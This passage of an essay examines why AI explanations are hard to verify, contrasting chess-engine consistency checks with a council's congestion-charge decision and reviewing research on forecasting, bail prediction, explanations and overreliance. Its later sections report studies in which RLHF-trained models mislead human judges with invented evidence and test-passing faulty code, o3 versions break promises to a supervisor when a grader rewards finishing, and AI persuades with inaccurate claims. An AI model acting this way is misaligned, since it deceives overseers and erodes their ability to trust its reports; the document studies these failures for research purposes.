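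More search makes failures rarer, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions, recommended-move failures became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the failure. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it continued, making failures ten times rarer would take between 13 and 80 times as much search.

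Rare failures can also be easier to find than random sampling suggests. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest differences. When Leela searched 1,600 positions, the share of differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% in random positions to 0.09% in one run of the algorithm. Someone trying to exploit a program can use the same method, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions is less reassuring than it looks.

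Stockfish was also inconsistent, and the results suggest that playing strength and consistency differ. Fluri and colleagues compared two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one with a neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation method. They let each version search enough positions to match Leela's strength, about 81,000 for the neural version and 4.1 million for the older one. The older version had fewer large inconsistencies on all four checks. When they cut its search to 81,000 positions, that advantage disappeared, so the extra search probably accounted for most of it.

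### Forecasts and legal decisions

The same method works outside games, because it needs only a rule that connects the answers. Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast events years ahead. They scored each violation of such a rule from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
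| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, does so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The men's 100-metre record is an example of the third rule, because it cannot get slower from one year to the next. Under Bayes' rule, for two events A and B, the chance of B times the chance of A given B must equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A, because both products are the chance that A and B both happen.

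The researchers suggest that complicated checks like this last one may keep finding faults as models improve. They may be right, but the 58.8% is not comparable with the other figures. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over four percentage points counts as a strong violation. For the first rule, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 100% by more than 20 points. GPT-4's small improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule is better evidence, since the threshold was the same for both models.

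Random variation in the answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on rewording. The models are from 2023 and much weaker than current ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but a problem found in a follow-up experiment may have lasted longer. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. The researchers treat the effect on the other rules as weak evidence, but it suggests that training a model to pass one check may not make its forecasts more consistent in general.

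In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measure inconsistency using arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that bus journeys will get faster and a 45% chance that they won't. Someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome, at 70 pence and 45 pence, with each bet paying £1 if it comes true. The seller collects £1.15, pays out £1 and keeps 15 pence. Measuring this guaranteed profit puts violations of different rules on a common scale.

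The same paper uses arbitrage to correct forecasts. Its ArbitrageForecaster replaces an existing forecaster's answers with ones that remove the guaranteed profit, such as 63% and 37% in the bus example. Applying several rules one after another can favour whichever comes last, so the method gives them weights. The corrected forecaster generates related questions to correct each answer. It may still be inconsistent, because when someone later asks it one of those questions directly, it generates a new set with slightly different wording. Paleka and colleagues expected the method to work best for opposites, because the opposite of an opposite is usually close to the original sentence.

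The right answer in a legal decision may never become known. If a judge refuses bail, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed a crime while free. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a lesser and a more serious offence. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects, or 5%, it refused bail on one record but granted it on a worse version. At least one of those two decisions must be wrong, even if nobody knows whether the suspect deserved bail.

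Another experiment used a model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the model's decision only when the original prediction was close to 50%. When the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while 7% changed in the other direction. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the new wordings and the researchers checked them by hand, but a few may still have altered the meaning, in which case a changed decision would not necessarily be an error.

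### Answers that agree and are still wrong

Answers can pass every consistency check and still be false. An engine that rated every chess position as equal would pass all four tests that Fluri and colleagues gave Leela. A model that refused bail to everybody would never favour a defendant with a worse record. Real mistakes can also be consistent. If KataGo rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, it will probably do the same after someone rotates the board, so a rotation test would not detect the mistake.

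For the congestion charge, a councillor could check whether the reasons for the plan are consistent. Suppose the AI system forecasts that 10,000 fewer people a day will come into the centre by car. It also predicts that shops won't be harmed, because the total number of visitors will stay at 200,000. The councillor asks separately about every other way of getting there, and the system forecasts 4,000 more people by bus and no change in the numbers who walk, cycle or take the train. Together, these forecasts imply a total of 194,000 visitors, which contradicts the reason given for why shops won't be harmed.

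Here P is the condition that all the answers concern the same day under the same plan, and that the categories count every visitor exactly once. Q is the requirement that the changes add up. They don't, because losing 10,000 visitors and gaining 4,000 leaves 194,000. At least one forecast is wrong, but the councillor cannot tell which from the arithmetic. Fewer people may give up driving than the system expects, more may take the bus, or the centre may lose 6,000 visitors a day, which would hurt the shops. The councillor has at least learned that the claim about the shops depends on how many drivers will switch to the bus, which the council can investigate before it votes.

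If the councillor points out the discrepancy, the system might raise its bus forecast to 10,000. The figures would then add up, but if the system chose the new number only to correct the total, the councillor would know no more than before about how many people will take the bus.

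## What makes checking cheap in games, and what do real plans lack?

The AI system's forecast of 10,000 extra bus passengers can be wrong even if it is consistent with everything else the system predicts, and the councillor has no quick way to find out. A chess player who doubts a prediction can play on to test it. Several properties of chess make this possible, and a congestion charge lacks most of them.

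| Property | Chess | Congestion charge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, known rules | The rules fix every legal move and its result | No rulebook fixes how drivers respond to a price |
| Full view of the state | Both players see every piece | The council has counts and samples of trips and sales |
| Return to the same position | Anyone can set up the pieces again | The council cannot rerun the year without the charge |
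| Agreed measure of success | Win, draw or loss | Traffic speed, clean air, revenue and shop takings may conflict |
| Result within seconds | An engine gives a score almost at once | Effects on shops may take years to appear |
| Opponents who can be simulated | An engine supplies the strongest reply | Nobody can compute how drivers and shopkeepers will react |
| No harm from failed trials | A bad line costs nothing | A bad scheme costs money and may close shops |

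These properties support each other. Because chess has complete rules and hides nothing, anyone can set up a position again from a single line of text. Resetting takes no effort and results arrive in seconds, so an engine can try millions of continuations. The engine also looks for the opponent's best reply, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what might be wrong with a move, as the councillor does with a plan. If drivers start parking just outside the boundary, the council will find out only if somebody thought to count cars there.

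### Why returning to the same position matters most

A reason is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who says that the charge will speed up the buses means that they would be slower without it. If the council could see the results of the charge within seconds but could never go back, it would know what the shops took in under the charge, but not what they would have taken in without it. If each trial instead lasted a full year, but the council could then restore the city exactly as it was and run the year again without the charge, it could compare the two results after two years.

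The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He considers a unit u, such as a person, a room or a city, and two treatments it could receive, t and c. If Y is the result that matters, the effect of t compared with c is

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Nobody can observe both terms, because the unit receives only one treatment. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we will never know how that child would have done on the old one. In chess, u is a position, t and c are two possible moves, and an engine supplies both terms.

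Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which need assumptions that are usually untestable. One is to try the treatments in turn on the same unit, as people do when they flick a switch to see whether it controls a light. This is safe if the result doesn't depend on timing (temporal stability) and the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one (causal transience). A chess position meets both conditions, since the same moves will be available tomorrow and earlier attempts leave no trace on the board. A city probably meets neither. Fuel prices change from year to year, and a driver who sold her car because of the charge will not drive in again the week after the council lifts it.

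The other way is to study many units and compare averages. If researchers assign a new diet at random to half of several thousand people, the difference between the two groups estimates the diet's average effect, but doesn't show what the diet did for any one person. The council has only one city. It could look at other cities that introduced a charge, but those cities weren't chosen at random. Holland points out that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about.

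New York has charged drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025, at $9 for a car during the day. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used data from other large US cities to estimate what would have happened in New York without the toll. They found that the toll raised traffic speeds in the zone by 11% and had little effect on consumer spending or the number of people on foot. Speeds also rose outside the zone, so traffic avoiding the toll did not, on balance, slow the surrounding roads. This is useful evidence for a councillor who is worried about shops, but the estimates depend on the other cities being a good guide to New York without a toll, which nobody can observe.

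The toll's measured effect depends heavily on what traffic speeds are compared with. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's speed indicator, which uses yellow taxis, fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. A fall over time need not contradict the 11% gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffic moved at 8 miles an hour before the toll and would have slowed to 7 without it. An 11% gain on 7 gives about 7.8, which is slower than before the toll but faster than without it.

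### Decisions that hide their own test

Some decisions, such as a judge's refusal of bail, determine which outcomes we can observe. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Of the defendants denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear in court, typically because of something extreme such as escape or death. The rest appeared because they were in jail, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have appeared if released.

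Anyone who trains a model to predict failures to appear has to decide what to do with these cases. Steging and Zbiegień tried five methods:

- accept the recorded outcomes;
- assume that every detained defendant would have failed to appear;
- leave the detained defendants out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants whose cases looked like those of detained ones;
- give each detained defendant the outcome of the most similar released ones.

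Each method needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Changing the method changed the predictions, sometimes more than changing the type of model did, but it had little effect on accuracy where the outcome was known. Across three types of model and all five methods, the scores on those cases ranged from 9.8 to 11.5, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 is no better than chance. These scores therefore give little reason to prefer one method, and even a method that clearly scored best on the known cases might do badly on the people judges chose to detain.

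Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive beyond criminal justice. A bank that turns down a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from the old way. Similarly, if the council rejects the charge, there will be no traffic under the charge to compare with the AI system's forecast, so nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong.

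### From chess to public policy

Many activities fall between chess and a congestion charge, keeping some of the useful properties and losing others. Poker has complete rules and an agreed measure of success, but players can't see each other's cards, and luck affects every hand. Suppose a player of Texas hold'em, the most popular form, bets everything on two aces against an opponent's two kings before any of the five shared cards appear. She will win about four times in five, so losing once is hardly evidence that she bet badly. With both hands face up, a program can go through all 1,712,304 possible sets of shared cards and calculate the exact odds. But she didn't know about the kings when she bet, so whether the bet was good depends on every hand the opponent might have played in the same way.

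Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. It has no dice, and everyone can see the whole board, but not what the others have promised each other. A player who gives "France will support my attack" as a reason is predicting what another person will do. In chess, an engine can assume the strongest possible reply, because a plan that works against that reply works against all the others. A Diplomacy player who assumed the worst of everybody would never form an alliance, so a program that tests a Diplomacy plan has to imitate how people behave. Testing the plan twice on the same people would not work, because they would remember who had lied to them.

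Like board games, driving gives quick results, and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. But the physical world has no complete rulebook, sensors miss things, and a failed trial can kill someone. If the explanation for a car's braking is that a cyclist "was about to turn", nobody can put the street back as it was and see what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going.

Public policy produces results slowly, and people may disagree about what they mean. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*, describes a study by New York's health department of the toll's first year. Curtis (2026), in *One Year Later, Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been a Failure*, treats the unchanged air quality as a failure of the toll. Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page carries a reply by Charles Komanoff headlined "Congestion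 Pricing Was Never About Air Quality". Neither side disputes the finding, but they disagree about what the toll was for, and more air monitors would not settle that. Warren gives the programme's goals as less traffic and more money for public transport, which is closer to Komanoff's view.

The harm from a failed trial also varies. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug on patients is informative but may kill them, and the safer test in a petri dish may not show what the drug does to patients. Someone training an AI system to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one and eventually let the system run a company, with each step riskier than the last but closer to the real goal.

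Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on making superintelligent AI safe can't rely on later work to expose errors, because an overconfident conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. They contrast this with most fields, where later work often exposes earlier errors. Even among those fields, repeated testing has worked better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

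### Different ways of being hard to verify

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

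Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Choosing a chess move meets all five of his conditions, but explaining the move does not. This fits the results for the chess model Queen, which played at roughly grandmaster level but still made serious errors in its explanations. The congestion charge fails nearly every condition.

Wei's list does not include a return to the same position, perhaps because many of his examples are puzzles such as sudoku, where a solution is right or wrong regardless of what would have happened otherwise. He points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or tests for a program. The council could likewise decide before the vote which figures would count as harm to the shops. That might prevent an argument like the one over New York's air, but it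 would not show how the shops would have done without the charge.

One objection to dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify is that the hard ones have little in common. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from those whose goal is clear but whose success is difficult to check. The congestion charge raises at least four different problems. Counting the cars that enter the centre each day is possible but expensive, because the council needs cameras. The shops' takings for next year can't be known yet. People may still disagree about whether the charge has succeeded after all the figures are in. And nobody will ever observe what the shops would have taken next year without the charge. Wei's example of a slow check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to evaluate. But with enough volunteers and time, researchers could get a fairly good answer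 about the diet's average effect. The council can't expect as good an answer about the charge's effect on its one city.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a more formal distinction. It starts from how uncertain the right output is and defines R* as the share of that uncertainty which the available information removes. The rest has two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

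The term δᵣ covers existing information that someone could supply, such as the result of another medical test, while δᵤ covers questions with no fixed answer, such as how good a poem is. Both are zero for a formal proof. Disagreement over what a toll is for belongs under δᵤ, but the shops' takings in a year without the toll don't fit well under either term, because they seem to be a definite amount that nobody can look up.

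Some people reply that much of what we cannot check today will be easy to check in six months, once a plan's predictions have come true or failed. New York's toll gives this some support. Its opponents and planning-stage environmental assessments had projected that traffic avoiding the zone would make the air dirtier along roads such as the Cross Bronx Expressway. According to Warren, the health department found no such increase in pollution in the first year. The city's air had been improving for nearly two decades, so that trend could hide a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

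Waiting does not solve everything, though. After six months the council will already have adopted the plan, so the results can help it amend the scheme but come too late for the vote. The council also will not see how the city would have done without the charge. And a bad result may not show which reason was wrong. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on how easy it is to check other people's work, one contributor imagines a company where 100 workers each make a part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. The launch fails, and even afterwards the worker who made one connector cannot tell whether it caused the failure. Similarly, if the city's shops do badly, the cause could be the price of the charge, too few buses or a recession.

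People disagree about how often this happens. The essay's author suspects that most household goods have flaws worth paying to fix, which buyers miss because they don't know what to look for. A commenter who looked closely at popular products found mostly good ideas. The author thinks the question can be tested, but that doing so would be very expensive. In the same discussion, the disagreement among so many smart people is offered as evidence that answers are often hard to verify.

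### Why a correct prediction does not prove the reason

A forecast can come true even if the reason behind it is false. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made this argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* about computer models such as those that predict how radioactive waste will spread underground. They hold that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. Pure mathematics is a closed system, and so is a chess ending covered by a tablebase.

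In their everyday example of an open system, a person says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete. On another day, a visitor finds her working at home and concludes that it must be raining, but the weather is lovely and she has stayed in because she decided the paper is important. The visitor mistakenly treats a result that a theory predicts as proof of the theory.

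A model of an open system always depends on extra assumptions, many of which nobody has checked. When its prediction fails, the modellers often can't tell whether the main idea or one of these assumptions is wrong. When the prediction succeeds, a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out. Suppose the AI system forecasts 200,000 daily visitors under the charge because 10,000 people will switch from cars to buses. Only 4,000 switch, but a new museum attracts 6,000 other people. The total matches the forecast even though the explanation was wrong, so another city that copies the scheme without opening a museum could get fewer visitors than it expects.

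Modellers often adjust a model until it matches one part of the past data and then test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does badly on this test, so the modellers adjust it again, which makes the remaining data part of the fitting. They also cite a review of five studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. Five studies is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on what counts as accurate. But the usual causes of such failures, misunderstanding the system or not anticipating a change in conditions, apply equally to a traffic model.

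Modellers disagree about whether such models can be validated. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecology, notes that some consider validation essential and others think a model can only be shown to be wrong. Part of the disagreement is about the word "validate". Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more credible, especially if numerous and varied, but object to calling this proof. They think models are most useful for challenging what people already believe, and that scientists should be suspicious when asked for a model that confirms a result chosen in advance.

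## What happens to explanations that nobody can check?

A councillor who cannot test the reasons for a congestion charge still has to decide how much weight to give them. Experiments have mostly failed to confirm the assumption, held by many researchers, that seeing the reasons for advice helps people tell good advice from bad.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. They count decisions as improved only if the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding but justified, because when the system is better than the person, an explanation can raise the person's score just by persuading them to follow the system's advice every time, and the system could have done as well by itself.

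The main example is a maze. An AI system has to decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. A valid path proves that the answer is yes, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

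Fok and Weld then suppose that the maze has three exits and the system must choose the one closest to the start. Drawing the path to that exit no longer helps much, because the person doesn't know how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help, but they did not test this, and the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest. The congestion charge is more like this second maze. Even if the councillor could confirm that the charge will speed up the buses, the council would still need to know whether bus lanes or higher parking fees would do it better.

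Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both unaided people and the system alone. In three more, they outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The other five showed clear gains, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. One involved mazes, and the rest involved trivia or other questions with known answers.

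In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features had most influenced the system's answer, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. Such an explanation may help a developer find faults in the system, but a judge can't tell from it whether the defendant will reoffend.

The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and some cases are debatable. For example, they classify written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in an experiment where the arguments were fixed, but as verifiable in a similar one where people could interact with the system. All the tasks also had outcomes that the researchers could score. Nobody could run the same experiment on a plan whose success is never known, so the conclusion about such plans depends more on the argument than on the list.

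### How much work a check takes

An explanation that people can check doesn't help if they don't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system recommended one. It was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

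In small and medium-sized mazes, drawing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was drawn. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against the alternatives. The path saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but it saves a lot in a large one.

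The other experiments fit this account. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn path but worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them was tedious. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

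Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the drawn path to showing the future course of a chess game. The comparison is fair, but their experiments guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which real explanations don't. A wrong forecast of next year's shop takings may come with a page of reasoning in which every statement the councillor can look up is true.

More recently, researchers have studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. These agents usually leave a record of what they did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to examine how well people find errors using these records.

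In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the process looked reasonable, and one added that they would have done something similar.

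For the last study, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary record, but that difference means little with only 12 people. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed to this higher confidence, because the interface put one beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false.

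These results fit Fok and Weld's argument a little awkwardly. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, so checking had probably become easier, yet their decisions hardly improved. However, they had a web browser in both conditions, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit. The increase in confidence is also uncertain, since its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

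### Learning whom to trust

Someone who can't check an adviser's reasons may still be able to learn how often the adviser is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. With some participants it argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and with others it always argued for the wrong one.

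Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two models. Hearing four bad arguments in a row did not make people noticeably more suspicious of the fifth. Participants could not look anything up, and experts might have done better. But each question had a correct answer that a person could in principle reach by thinking, and the councillor can't expect that of a forecast.

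A track record shows how often an adviser is right, but not which of its recommendations to trust. Fok and Weld point out that a person who always follows the better adviser can never do better than that adviser. They still think following it can be sensible, and they criticise the usual definition of over-reliance for making that judgement depend on luck. Suppose a bank lends to two applicants with identical details because an AI system recommends it, and only one repays. On the usual definition, the bank was right to follow the system for the applicant who repaid and over-relied on it for the other, although the two applications were identical. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the bank could expect the system to judge better than its own staff.

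To apply this standard, the council would need a basis for its expectation, such as the results of the system's earlier transport plans. If the system has never recommended a congestion charge, its record in chess or programming is a poor substitute.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the raters cannot tell a true explanation from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward.

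*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program. The researchers trained the models to win approval and had people judge the models' output before and after training. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten student programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

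The training signals were meant to resemble ordinary human approval. For reading, one signal imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of users of a public chatbot site. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest official tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly write simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
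|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

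Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its bad arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test the judge had written but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version before training.

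A simple calculation shows how much this can reduce the value of a reviewer's approval. Let p be the share of recommendations that are good, a the share of good ones that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of bad ones that the reviewer accepts. The chance that an accepted recommendation is good is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose half of all recommendations are good and the reviewer accepts 90% of those. If the reviewer also accepts 41.0% of the bad ones, the rate before training in the first row of the table, an accepted recommendation has a 69% chance of being good. If the reviewer accepts 65.1% of the bad ones, the chance is only 58%, not much better than the 50% chance before review.

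Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. This remedy requires someone who knows the correct answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that claims are easiest to audit when something other than the model's own judgment determines success, such as a proof checker in mathematics. A developer who trains a model to explain transport plans has no such checker and may have to rely on what readers find convincing.

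Wen and colleagues used small models that are now badly out of date, so the models' error rates do not carry over to current systems. The judges were also short of time, and would surely have caught more mistakes with an afternoon for each passage. Extra time helps much less with a forecast about shops.

Newer evidence suggests that training can make a model respond to whoever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two.

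The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that does what its developers intend.

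The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the researchers did not study explanations of plans. If the same tendency extended to explanations, a model would give whatever reasons it expected the grader to accept. This would do little harm in chess if the grader could check the reasons with an engine. But a grader judging the reasons for a congestion charge might reward a false one as readily as a true one.

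### Persuasion on matters of policy

Language models are already very good at changing people's minds about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people used written conversations to try to persuade members of the public to support positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

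The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and reply length, they made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

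These conversations were about real policy questions, so they resemble the councillor's position more closely than mazes do. But the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, whereas a council would presumably ask for an assessment. The listeners were also survey participants who had no decision to make and no staff to look things up for them. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though that may not help a council that votes the next morning.

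In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that public bodies are not prepared for this kind of fluency. With an older program that predicts one thing, such as the risk of reoffending, analysts can vary the inputs and see which ones change the result. A general-purpose language model writes a justification in prose, which Relins and Birks consider only "the appearance of explanation". They want police forces to stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence that they are safe. Their paper contains no new data, but the findings on persuasion make its argument more plausible.

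### When experts deserve trust without an explanation

People relied on advice they couldn't check long before AI. A chess master often sees a good move within seconds and may struggle to explain it, but we have good reason to trust it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such intuitions are reliable. They started from opposite sides, since Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure.

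In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, because similar patterns recur across games and an opponent usually punishes a bad move within minutes. An environment can be regular even if luck plays a part, as in poker, where the odds are stable and a serious player sees many thousands of hands.

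Neither condition holds for someone who forecasts politics decades ahead. Revolutions and wars have many causes, which never recur in the same combination, and the forecaster may have retired before the outcome is known. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. One of his examples, taken from the doctor Lewis Thomas, is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He felt their tongues, one patient after another, without washing his hands. Many of them soon developed typhoid, which made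 his predictions convincing, but he had probably given it to them.

The two conditions seem to apply to AI systems as well as to people. A program that has played millions of games of Go has had excellent feedback on its moves. No system can have had comparable feedback on congestion charges, because few cities have introduced them and the effects take years to measure. Even in chess and Go, the feedback is on the moves, not on the reasons given for them.

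### A convincing reason that a trial refuted

By the 1970s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, published by Japanese heart specialists, says that doctors prescribed them for this purpose before anyone had verified that they prevented sudden deaths.

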